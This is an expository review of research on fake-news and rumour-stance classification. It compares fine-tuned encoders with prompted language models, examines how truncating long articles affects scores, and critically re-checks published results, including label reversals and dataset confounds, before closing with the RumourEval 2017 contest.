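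In Spanish, XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.577, little better than guessing, while ModernBERT-large scored 0.863, possibly because XLM-RoBERTa lost the text beyond its input limit. The Portuguese articles also exceed that limit on average, yet XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.957 on them and beat both versions of ModernBERT.

The amount of training data is a better explanation. XLM-RoBERTa had 5,760 articles to learn from in Portuguese and only 676 in Spanish. A long context window didn't guarantee a good result in Spanish, where Qwen2.5 scored 0.675. ModernBERT's success in Spanish is also surprising because its developers trained it mainly on English text and code. To isolate the effect of cutting articles short, researchers would need to give one model the same articles at several lengths.

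### The prompts

The three decoders trained to follow instructions also classified the test items from prompts, with no fine-tuning. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step, and wrote the Spanish and Portuguese prompts in those languages. They tried the following kinds:

- The general prompt tells the model that it is a fake news expert, asks it to decide between true and fake, and specifies the form of the answer.
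- The expert-definition prompt adds a definition of fake news as deliberately made, sensational or misleading material that imitates the mainstream press.
- The codebook prompt adds ten criteria, each with a description of real and fake news.
- The guided chain-of-thought prompt makes the model work through six steps before it answers, such as checking for vague sources and judging the emotional tone.
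- The few-shot prompts add labelled examples to the general prompt, chosen either at random or for their variety.

A codebook should help when a label follows rules that a model can't guess, such as Lee and colleagues' rule for anti-billionaire sentiment. The fake-news codebook instead describes what fake news tends to look like, using criteria about the source, the tone and how specific the report is. Several of these criteria, such as the reputation of the source, can't be applied to a bare headline. The headline "Ardmouth council admits chemical spill in reservoir" names a real body, uses neutral language and makes no absurd claim, so it counts as real by the criteria that do apply.

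The table shows the best score that any of the three models reached with each kind of prompt and after fine-tuning.

| Method | FakeNewsNet | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 0.551 | 0.469 | 0.304 |
| Expert definition | 0.549 | 0.194 | 0.315 |
| Codebook | 0.580 | 0.422 | 0.335 |
| Guided chain-of-thought | 0.623 | 0.167 | 0.315 |
| Random examples, best number | 0.570 | 0.679 | 0.364 |
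| Varied examples, best number | 0.531 | 0.257 | 0.356 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.976 |

On FakeNewsNet, the best prompted result was 0.623, from Mistral Nemo with chain-of-thought. That is 32 points below the fine-tuned base Llama and no better than calling every headline real. The codebook helped Mistral Nemo a little but barely changed the other two models' scores. These results fit the earlier evidence that GossipCop's celebrity stories contain little information that prompted models can use.

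### Scores below chance

The Spanish and Portuguese results are stranger because some models did worse than random guessing. Half of the test articles in each language are fake, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With the general prompt, Mistral Nemo was right on 14.5% of the Spanish articles and Llama on 21%. In Portuguese, no model got above 44% with any prompt.

Mistral Nemo's accuracy was 14.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must be telling the two classes apart quite well. Swapping all its answers would raise its accuracy to 85.5%, about the same as the best fine-tuned model's. A scoring program with the labels reversed would produce exactly this pattern. Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor results to small models' inability to use their knowledge of the world properly, but a model with that problem would be guessing and would score about 50%.

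Qwen's low accuracy in Spanish seems to have a different cause, which is that many of its answers were unreadable. With the general prompt, its accuracy was 0.335 but its weighted F1 was 0.469. On a balanced test with two labels, weighted F1 can't be higher than accuracy if every answer is one of the two labels. Unreadable answers can make it higher because they count as wrong, which lowers recall but not precision. If they were spread evenly over the real and fake articles, about 57% of Qwen's answers were unreadable, and about 78% of the rest were correct. The researchers write that a change to the answer format had removed about 99% of unreadable answers, but the change doesn't seem to have worked for Qwen in Spanish.

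Qwen's Spanish scores are another sign of trouble. It scored 0.659 with nine random examples in the prompt and 0.236 with ten, and one extra example is very unlikely to cause a 42-point drop.

None of this makes it likely that prompting would have beaten fine-tuning. Qwen's best Spanish score, 0.679, is plausible but still 18 points below ModernBERT-large. However, the size of the gap in Spanish and Portuguese probably reflects how the answers were scored more than differences between the models, so it is not a reliable guide to how well prompting works in either language.

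### Choosing examples for the prompt

The researchers tested between one and ten randomly chosen examples, and the effect of adding more depended on the model and the dataset. On articles with a strong partisan slant, Llama's score fell from 0.751 with one example to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. Mistral Nemo improved on the same articles, from 0.716 with one example to 0.784 with seven. Llama improved on partisan headlines, from 0.758 with one example to 0.811 with nine.

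Length may be part of the reason. The partisan articles average 735 tokens, so ten of them put more than 7,000 tokens between the instruction and the article that Llama has to judge, while ten headlines take up about 130 tokens.

Random selection can also produce several near-identical examples. To avoid this, Maggini and colleagues tried a determinantal point process, a method of drawing a random set that favours variety. A model called Sentence-BERT first turns every candidate example into a list of numbers, and a matrix **K** records how similar each pair of candidates is. The probability of drawing a particular set Y is

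P(Y) = det(**K**_Y) / det(**K** + **I**)

where **K**_Y is the part of **K** that covers the chosen examples, **I** is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant in the numerator is 1 − s². It equals 0.19 for a pair with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.99 for a pair with a similarity of 0.1. The denominator is the same for every set, so the method picks the dissimilar pair about five times as often.

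Choosing varied examples instead of random ones made little difference to the results. Varied examples sometimes reduced the spread between runs, but random examples gave a higher best score on all three fake-news datasets. The method measures variety in the examples' content, and a varied set doesn't necessarily show a model how to tell real news from fake.

### The other tasks

Encoders were better at detecting partisan slant, where RoBERTa-large averaged 0.857 and the best decoder 0.815. Decoders were far better at labelling news as left, centre or right, where Mistral Nemo averaged 0.788, the best encoder reached 0.675 and no prompted model scored above 0.476. The paper reports Mistral Nemo's average as 0.849, but the model's two scores are 0.787 and 0.789.

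On harmful tweets about COVID-19, the two types were close, and the scores are hard to interpret. Only 3% of the Bulgarian test tweets are harmful, so labelling every tweet harmless would score about 0.955, higher than any fine-tuned decoder. Codebooks helped more here than on the other tasks, perhaps because "harmful" needs more explaining than "fake". Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores sharply, with Mistral Nemo's falling from 0.720 to 0.252 on the English tweets. Maggini and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to languages the models saw too little of in training, but that can't be the reason in English.

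The researchers report that decoders did better after fine-tuning than with any prompt in 28 of 33 cases across the ten datasets. The right count seems to be 25 of 30, because three prompted models and ten datasets make 30 pairs, and the published scores include five exceptions. Three of the exceptions involve partisan slant. The only one on fake news is Qwen in Spanish, where prompting scored 0.4 points higher. Fine-tuning usually won even though the comparison favoured prompting, whose best score on most datasets is the highest of 19 test results.

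### Larger prompted models

Maggini and colleagues left out large commercial models such as GPT and Claude because of cost and because other researchers can't reliably reproduce results from closed models. Their hardware couldn't run larger open models. Their results therefore apply to small models from 2024, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Text Classification*, did include larger models. They also used FakeNewsNet, but took 214 full articles from its political part, PolitiFact. Half of the articles were fake, and the average length was 593 tokens. They tried ten prompts on each model. Llama 3 70B had a weighted F1 of 0.911 to 0.944, compared with 0.930 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. GPT-4 Turbo did worse, at 0.817 to 0.837.

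Llama's best prompt and RoBERTa differed by about three articles, so they performed about equally well. This is a good result for prompting, since RoBERTa learned from roughly 170 labelled articles in each round of testing and Llama needed none. But the articles had been public for years, so Llama's training data may have included them. They may also be easy to classify, since naive Bayes, a simple method based on word frequencies, scored 0.900.

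Even the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.892 with the plainest prompt, while its successor, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 0.364 on Maggini and colleagues' headlines. Both studies name FakeNewsNet as their dataset, but the first tested political articles and Maggini and colleagues tested mostly celebrity headlines. A claim that prompting "fails on FakeNewsNet" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which part of the dataset was tested and how much of each article the model received.

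### A fine-tuned GPT-4o

Developers can fine-tune some commercial models too. They upload prompts paired with correct answers, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on its own machines. The developer can choose only a few settings and never receives the weights.

Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025), in *Fake News Detection and Classification*, compared prompting with fine-tuning for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They used WELFake, which merges four older collections into one of about 72,000 articles. To give every model the same text, they removed all articles longer than 2,560 characters, which they took to be about 512 tokens. From the remaining fifth or so, they drew 5,000 articles, half real and half fake, and used 3,200 for training, 800 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They also trained BERT and a convolutional neural network, an older design that detects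 short patterns of words.

| Model | Accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 98.6% | $54.30 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 98.6% | $6.52 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97.5% | $2.54 |
| Convolutional network | 58.6% | $0.14 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 12.3% | none |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 24.3% | none |

The comparison of 98.6% with 58.6% is the most striking, but it is also the least informative because the convolutional network, which scored 58.6%, was poorly trained. It had no earlier training on general text, yet the researchers gave it the three passes and small adjustments that suit a pre-trained model. Its error at the end of training was 0.625, and a model that gives every article a 50% chance of being fake has an error of 0.693, so the network had barely begun to learn. With proper training it would probably have done much better. Roumeliotis and colleagues cite a convolutional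 network from 2020 that reached 98.36% on another fake-news benchmark.

BERT, the fairer comparison, made 25 mistakes on the 1,000 test articles, while GPT-4o made 14. The gap is small, and chance could account for much of it. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o at about an eighth of the training cost, which also suggests that this test is too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

The prompted scores are far below chance, as they were in Spanish and Portuguese, but here the likely cause is easier to find. The prompt asked for a 0 if the article was fake and a 1 if it was not, but it told the model to put this number in a field named "fake", which suggests that 1 means fake. The description of the dataset also gives 0 as the label for real articles in one place and for fake articles in another. If the answers or the labels were reversed, GPT-4o's accuracy without fine-tuning was 87.7%.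 Roumeliotis and colleagues instead took the low scores as evidence that the models need task-specific training. They found that two simpler prompts didn't help.

Fine-tuning fixes this kind of confusion because a model trained on thousands of examples learns whichever convention the labels follow. The 98.6% figure is therefore sound, but it measures a narrow ability. The training and test articles were drawn at random from the same merged collection, so a model can do well by learning how the four original collections differ in style, subject and publisher. One of the four is named after Reuters, so a model may be able to recognise the agency's articles, as Iceland's models apparently did in ISOT.

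## What happens when long articles are cut to fit

Hu and colleagues gave BERT at most 170 tokens of each item, while Roumeliotis and colleagues discarded every article over about 512 tokens. Maggini and colleagues' Spanish and Portuguese results do not show clearly how much cutting articles hurts performance.

On the existing fake-news datasets, cutting articles to 512 tokens seems to lower a fine-tuned classifier's score by about a point, probably because words that predict the label appear throughout an article. There is much less evidence about prompted models, but current ones can usually process the whole article.

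### Why models have input limits

BERT, GPT and nearly all other language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention compares each token with every token in the text, so n tokens need n × n comparisons. That is 262,144 comparisons for 512 tokens, four times as many for 1,024 tokens and 64 times as many for 4,096. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* that memory use grows in the same way, so a long article may not fit on the developer's hardware.

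BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, because it uses a separate learned vector for each position in the text and Google trained only 512 of them. Special markers at the start and end take up two positions, which leaves 510 for the article.

At the start of the chatbot era, decoders had only somewhat larger limits. GPT-3.5 could at first handle 4,096 tokens, including its own answer. Later, GPT-4 Turbo could handle 128,000 tokens and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 200,000.

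The 72,134 articles in the WELFake collection average about 550 tokens, according to token counts in *Input-Length Effects on Transformer-based Misinformation Detection* (Shehnaj and Razzaq, 2026). Just over half are longer than 387 tokens, and those average 840. A 512-token limit keeps 61% of an 840-token article, and a 256-token limit keeps 30%. Across the whole collection, the 512-token limit keeps at most 68% of the text and the 256-token limit at most 41%.

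Individual articles vary widely around these averages. With a 512-token limit, the median article in the longer group, which has 645 tokens, loses about a fifth of its text, while the longest, which has 24,232 tokens, loses 98%.

### Ways to fit a long article into a model

The simplest method keeps the first 512 tokens and drops the rest. It suits news because reporters usually put the main facts first (the "inverted pyramid"). Another method keeps both the start and the end. *Investigating Text Shortening Strategy in BERT* (Mutasodirin and Prasojo, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on English text in which keeping the first 128 tokens and the last 382 worked best.

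Overlapping windows let a model with a short input limit process the whole article in pieces. If the Ardmouth story is 1,200 tokens long, 500-token windows that overlap by 50 tokens would cover tokens 1 to 500, 451 to 950 and 901 to 1,200. The overlap gives most sentences near a boundary some context on both sides.

The model might give the three windows probabilities of being fake of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, with the last one high because the council's invented admission comes near the end. The average is 0.47, so a rule that uses the average would label the article real, while one that uses the highest probability would label it fake. Using the highest probability is better for catching a single false passage, but it produces more false alarms on long articles, because they have more windows that could score high by accident.

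In training, each window takes the label of the whole article, so a window from a fake article counts as fake even if nothing in it is false. A developer can avoid this by combining the windows' vectors before the classification head, so that the model produces one probability for the whole article. Either way, as Dong and colleagues note, the model can't relate a token in one window to a token in another. It may therefore miss that the twelfth paragraph contradicts a claim in the headline.

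Another option is to replace the article with a summary. An extractive summary copies sentences from the article, while a model writes an abstractive summary in new words. Both can include material from any part of the article. But a model that rewrites a fake story in neutral prose removes the exaggerated wording that might have given it away, and it may add mistakes of its own.

Finally, developers can use an encoder designed for long inputs. Longformer, released in 2020, takes up to 4,096 tokens. It compares most tokens only with their neighbours within a fixed window, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. With a window of 512 tokens, a 4,096-token article needs about 2.1 million comparisons per layer instead of 16.8 million. Each layer passes information a little further, so distant tokens can still influence each other indirectly. A few tokens, such as the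 one whose vector goes to the classification head, also attend to the whole text.

BigBird, another encoder with a 4,096-token limit, adds links between randomly chosen tokens. ModernBERT combines layers that attend only to nearby text with layers that attend to all of it.

### Scores by article length

Shehnaj and Razzaq studied how text length affects fake-news detection. They merged four public datasets into what they describe as a pool of 157,690 items, half real and half fake. The datasets are WELFake, LIAR, a collection of articles about the 2024 US election, and FNC-1, which pairs headlines with articles.

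One study sorted the items into short (up to 145 tokens), medium (146 to 387) and long (over 387), and fine-tuned five models. For BERT and RoBERTa, it kept the first 256 and last 256 tokens of any item over the models' input limit. Longformer and BigBird received up to 4,096 tokens. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.840 | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| BERT | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.975 |
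| Longformer | 0.411 | failed | 0.979 |
| BigBird | 0.850 | 0.952 | 0.841 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| Median | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.975 |

Shehnaj and Razzaq conclude that length strongly affects scores, which rise steadily as items get longer. They recommend BERT or RoBERTa for items of up to 387 tokens and Longformer for longer ones, at least when catching as many fakes as possible is important. But RoBERTa had the best score on long items, and BERT was only 0.4 points behind Longformer. BERT and RoBERTa both did best on these long items, the only group in which they lost any text, so the rise in their scores can't come from how much of each article they processed.

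A better explanation is that the three groups contain different documents. The table shows where the items in each group came from, before balancing.

| Dataset | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election articles | 47% | 18% | 2% |
| WELFake | 20% | 37% | 67% |
| LIAR | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| FNC-1 | 11% | 45% | 31% |

Almost all of the LIAR claims are in the short group, and they are very hard to classify from their text alone. If a model got 60% of them and 95% of the other short items right, its accuracy on the group would be 87%, so LIAR alone would lower it by eight points. The long group is mostly WELFake, which is easy to classify. In Roumeliotis and colleagues' test, BERT reached 97.5% accuracy on WELFake articles short enough to need no cutting, so its score of 0.975 on long items is about what one would expect from the dataset, whatever the length.

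The labels are a bigger problem. FNC-1 is a stance dataset whose original labels record whether an article agrees with a headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. Shehnaj and Razzaq converted these labels to real and fake. They labelled 36,545 items real, which is also the number of unrelated pairs in the original data. For a large share of the medium and long items, the models were therefore probably learning whether a headline belonged to its article, which is much easier than detecting false news.

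The LIAR labels look reversed. The 7,134 LIAR items counted as fake match the number of statements that PolitiFact rated half-true or better. The published counts also include only 73,588 fake items before balancing, which is too few for a balanced pool with 78,845 fakes.

Shehnaj and Razzaq also left web addresses and site names in the text. The words that most strongly indicated a fake item included the name of the French satire site Le Gorafi. Among medium items, two of the strongest signs of real news look like journalists' Twitter handles. Articles often end with a line inviting readers to follow the writer, and keeping the last 256 tokens would preserve that line. The researchers acknowledge that such cues may not carry over to other sources and recommend testing on outlets the model wasn't trained on.

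It is also unclear exactly how the experiment was run, because the paper and the master's thesis behind it differ. The thesis, *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Input Length* (Shehnaj, 2025), describes removing web addresses and training a separate model for each length group. The paper describes keeping the addresses and training each architecture once, but later mentions 20 trained models. If each group had its own model, the groups differ in training data as well as length. BigBird's score on long items is 0.983 in the thesis and 0.841 in the paper.

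The median processing time across the models, which was Longformer's, rose from 0.37 seconds for a short item to 0.49 seconds for a long one. RoBERTa's time rose from 0.19 to 0.27 seconds. Shehnaj and Razzaq found that memory use barely changed with length, so in their set-up longer inputs mainly increased processing time.

### The same articles cut in different ways

To measure the effect of cutting, researchers need to shorten the same articles in several ways and change nothing else. Mhrez and Tajti (2026) did this in *Section-wise Stance Detection* for article stance, the task of deciding how an article relates to a headline. In rumour stance, the text to classify is a short reply. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on FNC-1 in English and a similar encoder on two smaller Arabic datasets. Each model received either the headline with the article's opening, ending or another segment, or the article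 without the headline.

The biggest difference came from removing the headline. On FNC-1, macro-F1 was 78.63% with the headline and the article's opening, using a 512-token limit, and 28.16% with the article alone. The headline is essential, as Mhrez and Tajti conclude from this result, but that already follows from the task. Nobody can decide whether an article about a town's water supply agrees with the headline "Ardmouth council admits chemical spill in reservoir" without seeing that headline. A program that always answered "unrelated" would score about 21%, so the model without headlines did only slightly better. The 50-point gap therefore has little to do with cutting long articles.

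Of the parts of the article compared, the opening gave the best results on all three datasets, though results from the ending improved with more tokens. The best length was 256 tokens for one Arabic dataset and 512 for the other two datasets. Mhrez and Tajti conclude that using only the opening is insufficient because it ignores evidence in the conclusion. That may be right, but their published scores include no case where combining the opening and ending beat using the opening alone.

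Mutasodirin and Prasojo tested ways of shortening Indonesian news articles. They used only articles of 210 to 460 tokens, which fit into BERT-type models whole, so they could compare each shortened version with the full text. They fine-tuned a small version of BERT to sort about 13,400 articles into six categories, repeating this for each way of shortening.

| Text given to the model | Macro-F1 |
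|---|---|
| Full article | 0.786 |
| First 70 tokens | 0.778 |
| Extractive summary written by people | 0.777 |
| First 35 and last 35 tokens | 0.776 |
| Abstractive summary written by people | 0.772 |
| Abstractive summary written by a model | 0.767 |
| Middle 70 tokens | 0.742 |
| Last 70 tokens | 0.737 |

The model lost less than a point when given only the first 70 tokens, about a fifth of an average article. It lost almost five points when given the end instead. However, the labels are categories such as sport and technology, which are usually obvious from the opening, whereas a false claim could be anywhere in an article.

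A label that depends on an article's details makes a better comparison. *Narratives to Numbers* (Hartley, 2025) used about 10,400 newspaper articles that people had labelled as discussing uncertainty about economic policy or not. Hartley fine-tuned three models separately at each input length and tested them on about 1,040 articles. The scores are F1 for the articles about policy uncertainty.

| Text given to the model | BERT | Longformer | Llama 3.1 8B |
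|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.561 |
| 128 tokens | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| 256 tokens | 0.738 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| 512 tokens | 0.737 | 0.730 | 0.766 |
| 1,024 tokens | not possible | 0.750 | 0.768 |
| 2,048 tokens | not possible | 0.767 | 0.775 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 512 tokens. Increasing the length from 512 to 2,048 tokens added 3.6 points for Longformer and 0.9 for Llama. When Hartley trained on articles up to 2005 and tested on later ones, the gains were 4.1 and 5.1 points. On a test this small, a one-point difference could easily be chance, but both models improved with length in both tests, so the effect is probably real.

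Hartley also split the test articles by whether they fitted within the limit. At 256 tokens, F1 was 0.81 for the 54 articles that fitted and 0.68 for the 986 that didn't. The gap may not be due to cutting alone, because short and long articles also differ in content, as Hartley points out. Shehnaj and Razzaq's comparison of length groups has the same weakness.

The choice of model may also matter more than the extra text. In *Beyond Token Limits*, Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) sorted bills, speeches and news in five languages into 21 policy topics, testing only on texts of at least 512 tokens. Longformer did about as well with 512 tokens as with 2,048, and the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, which was limited to 512 tokens, beat Longformer. Models trained on a mixture of short and long texts also did better on long texts than models trained only on long ones.

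### Fake news from titles, names and keywords

In *Is Less Really More?*, Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025) fine-tuned XLNet, an encoder-like model with no fixed input limit, to detect fake news using the full text of articles and several reduced versions. They used ReCOVery, a dataset of coronavirus news, and a general collection of real and fake news. ReCOVery's articles average about 1,000 tokens, and its labels reflect the publisher's credibility. The table gives accuracy.

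| Text given to the model | ReCOVery | Fake and real news |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| A quarter of the words, chosen as keywords, plus the title | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| A quarter of the words, chosen as keywords | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Title | 82.3% | 85.2% |
| Author's name | 77.0% | not available |

Scores fell 12 to 13 points when models saw only the title instead of the full article, so the body does help. But models given only a list of keywords scored within five points of those given the full text, and on one dataset models given only a list of names were right about nine times out of ten. A list of keywords can't make a claim, so a model that classifies it correctly must be relying on vocabulary and subject matter. If the same vocabulary appears throughout an article, removing the second half won't lower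 scores much.

Cao and colleagues present keywords as an alternative to full text that takes less compute, but their method chooses keywords by comparing each word's vector with a BERT vector for the entire article. A model therefore still has to process the whole article first, and BERT has a 512-token limit. The ReCOVery test set also has only 184 articles, so a two-point gap there is about four articles.

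Other results support the idea that a little text is enough on such datasets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports that F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922 after a cut to 50 words, on data in which length was itself a clue to the label. Mamtani and Bhure (2025) found in *Pooling Attention* that accuracy stayed stable "even with significant truncation" to between 15 and 40 tokens, but this finding doesn't apply to articles. They used LIAR, where the median statement is 17 tokens long, so most of their settings left most statements whole.

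### Summarising before classifying

A summary might do better than simply cutting an article short because it can include material from the end. In *Applying Automatic Text Summarization for Fake News Detection*, Hartl and Kruschwitz (2022) tested this on both parts of FakeNewsNet and on CT-FAN 21, a 2021 competition dataset with four labels (true, partially false, false and other).

The researchers gave BERT the original text in overlapping windows of 500 tokens, up to four per article, which was enough to cover more than 95% of the articles in full. They also produced an extractive and an abstractive summary of each article, each about 40% of its length. For the extractive summary, a program grouped similar sentences and chose those nearest the centre of each group. The program that wrote the abstractive summaries could take in only 1,024 tokens, so they had to split long articles for it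 too.

The scores are F1 for FakeNewsNet and macro-F1 for CT-FAN 21. Each is an average of ten runs.

| Text given to BERT | PolitiFact | GossipCop | CT-FAN 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, up to 512 tokens | 0.914 | 0.701 | 0.395 |
| Full text in overlapping windows | 0.921 | 0.705 | 0.406 |
| Extractive summary | 0.915 | 0.690 | 0.428 |
| Abstractive summary | 0.910 | 0.685 | 0.373 |
| Majority vote of the last three | 0.926 | 0.706 | not run |

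Using the windows instead of an ordinary BERT added 0.4 to 1.1 points, and the gain was statistically significant only on CT-FAN 21. This is the most direct estimate of how much a 512-token limit lowers scores on fake-news articles, and the effect is small. However, it comes from a single kind of model on older datasets, and BERT's score of 0.395 on CT-FAN 21 is so low that the model can't have been using much of the information in the articles.

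Summaries did no better than the original text on FakeNewsNet. Extractive summaries beat the windows by about two points on CT-FAN 21, while abstractive summaries did worst on all three datasets. This fits the idea that rewriting removes useful wording. He and colleagues' extracts seem to have removed useful wording on Weibo21 too.

Hartl and Kruschwitz also gave the model the article's web address, its author and the tweets that shared it. F1 on GossipCop rose from 0.706 to 0.923, a much larger gain than they got from any change in how they handled the text. The web address contributed most, so the model was probably learning which sites publish fake stories.

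### Prompted models and shortened articles

Cutting articles affects prompted models differently from fine-tuned classifiers. A classifier trained and tested on article openings can learn which features of an opening go with each label. A prompted model gets no such training, so it may label an article unreliable only because the text stops mid-sentence or before naming a source. Codebook criteria about vague sources, like those in Maggini and colleagues' prompts, could make this worse. Telling the model that the text is an excerpt might help.

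The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the Ardmouth article began with several accurate paragraphs about the town's water supply and then reported the invented admission. If a model received only the accurate paragraphs, "real" would be a reasonable answer, but it would be wrong for the article as a whole.

In 2024, the evidence suggested that prompted models did better with less text. Hosseini, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs*, tested Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on long texts. The models sorted BBC articles and posts from online discussion groups by topic, and predicted the score a reviewer had given a video game. The table shows average accuracy over the five models.

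| Text given to the model | BBC articles | Discussion posts | Game reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 1,150 | 3,450 | 2,120 |
| Full text | 54.0% | 35.2% | 36.0% |
| First seven sentences | 64.5% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| Last seven sentences | 57.9% | 39.1% | 50.7% |
| Seven random sentences | 57.6% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

Every shortened version beat the full text, even one made of seven sentences picked at random. Openings worked best for news, while the end of a game review was more useful than its opening, presumably because reviewers put their verdict there.

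The 54% accuracy on the BBC dataset is odd, though, because sorting its articles into business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology is easy, and old word-frequency classifiers score over 90%. The low score suggests that the models often failed to answer in the expected form. Hosseini and colleagues put the instruction before the text, so in a long prompt it came more than a thousand tokens before the model had to answer. The models may have responded to the article instead of classifying it.

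Other results also suggest that the failure wasn't general. Llama 3 8B, one of the five models, did well on full PolitiFact articles in Kostina and colleagues' tests, although those articles were shorter. The five models are more than two years old, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

A newer test on much longer documents points the other way. *LooGLE v2* (2025) tests models with questions about long real-world documents that require evidence from several places. The researchers cut out the middle of each document to fit limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Scores rose steadily with the limit, from 16.04 to 24.16 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the model was using at least some of the middle. But even the smallest limit is longer than almost any news article, and answering questions differs from classifying news.

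However, reading more text did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning. Sebők and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on a sample of 500 of their long documents, and all three did worse than the best fine-tuned encoder, which was limited to 512 tokens.

None of these experiments gave a prompted model the same real and fake articles at several lengths. A researcher could easily test the effect of length by sending the model each article as a headline, a 256-token opening, a 512-token opening and the full text, with the same instruction each time, and counting how often the verdict changed and in which direction. If shortening the articles made the model call more real news fake, the score alone might not show it, because the model could also catch more fakes.

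### What longer context windows have changed

A prompted model with a context window of 128,000 tokens or more can process almost any news article whole. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, still cuts the end off documents that don't fit. It never shortens the instructions, and it reserves part of the window for the answer because the prompt and the output share it. But the researchers note that most modern models can handle very long documents. Cutting news articles for a prompted model is now mainly a way to save money.

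Some researchers now split texts even when they would fit. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes an approach in which a program sends each piece to the model in a separate request and combines the answers. The reason given is a hypothesis that models may handle difficult criteria better in short passages. Using this approach for fake news again means choosing between averaging the verdicts and acting on the most suspicious one. Splitting could still be worthwhile for an article with a single invented paragraph, because the prompt could ask about each passage separately.

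A longer window also leaves room for a detailed codebook, labelled examples or documents relevant to the claim. But more text doesn't always help. Llama's score on partisan articles fell when Maggini and colleagues added examples to the prompt.

The encoder ModernBERT can take in most news articles without cutting them at 512 tokens, but published comparisons still often use fine-tuned encoders with that limit, partly because they are fast and need little compute.

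Cutting articles to fit adds another difference to control when comparing prompting with fine-tuning. If a prompted model receives the whole article and RoBERTa receives only the first 512 tokens, they differ in the text they receive as well as in their training. Judging by results on fake-news datasets, this probably puts RoBERTa at only a small disadvantage. The disadvantage could be larger on articles that mix accurate reporting with one false claim, but a dataset labelled by publisher is poorly suited to measuring that.

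## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rumour replies from Twitter

Twitter replies are short, so input limits hardly matter when classifying their stance on a rumour. The main difficulty is that most replies take no position, and fact-checkers want to find the few that do.

Shehata, Cohen and Clarke (2024), in *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the test set from the 2017 RumourEval contest. Both models scored lower at classifying stance than a program that always answers "comment". GPT-4 scored higher than any 2017 entrant at judging whether the rumours were true. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, the first because of how the contest measured success and the second because the rumours were years old when GPT-4 judged them.

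### The RumourEval contests

RumourEval ran in 2017 and 2019 as part of SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing. Both times, it had one task for labelling the stance of every post in a conversation, including the opening post, and another for deciding whether the rumour was true.

For 2017, Derczynski and colleagues supplied 297 training conversations about eight news events, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. The test set had 28 conversations, 20 about the same events and 8 about two new rumours, that Hillary Clinton had pneumonia and that the YouTuber Marina Joyce had been kidnapped. Of the 1,049 labelled test tweets, 778 were comments, 106 were queries, 94 were supports and 71 were denials. Journalists found 8 of the 28 rumours true and 12 false, and left 8 unverified.

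The truth task was meant to resemble a newsroom's situation during breaking news, so the rules barred evidence from after a rumour was resolved. Teams could use a copy of Wikipedia from 1 September 2016.

### How the best stance system of 2017 processed a conversation

Team Turing won the stance task with an accuracy of 0.784. Its system, branch-LSTM, splits a conversation into branches, each running from the opening tweet down to a reply that nobody answered (Kochkina, Liakata and Augenstein, 2017, *Turing at SemEval-2017 Task 8*).

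The Ardmouth conversation splits into four branches. Three contain the opening post and one reply, and the fourth contains the opening post, the denial and the reply to the denial, "Exactly, people will believe anything". The 28 test conversations split into 772 branches in the same way.

The system represents each tweet as the average of its words' 300-number vectors, along with simple features such as the number of negations and swear words, whether there is a question mark or a link, and how similar the tweet is to the one before it. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then processes the branch one tweet at a time and carries information forward, so the label for "Exactly" can depend on the denial above it. Further layers turn the output at each step into probabilities for the four labels. The opening tweet appears in every branch, so training counts repeated tweets only once.

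The table shows what the system did on the test set.

| True label | Labelled comment | Labelled query | Labelled support | Labelled deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment (778) | 760 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Query (106) | 69 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Support (94) | 67 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Deny (71) | 68 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The best system in the contest never used the label "deny". It labelled one denial, a sarcastic tweet that ended "real good evidence. Not!", as a comment.

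The network's record on support is worse than the table suggests. Kochkina and colleagues' scores by position in the conversation show that all 26 supporting tweets it labelled correctly were opening tweets. It labelled every opening tweet "support", which was right 26 times out of 28 because people who post a rumour usually present it as true. It found none of the 68 supporting replies or the 69 denials among the replies. A rule that labelled every opening tweet "support" and everything else "comment" would have scored 0.766, so the network's contribution beyond that rule was finding about a third of the queries.

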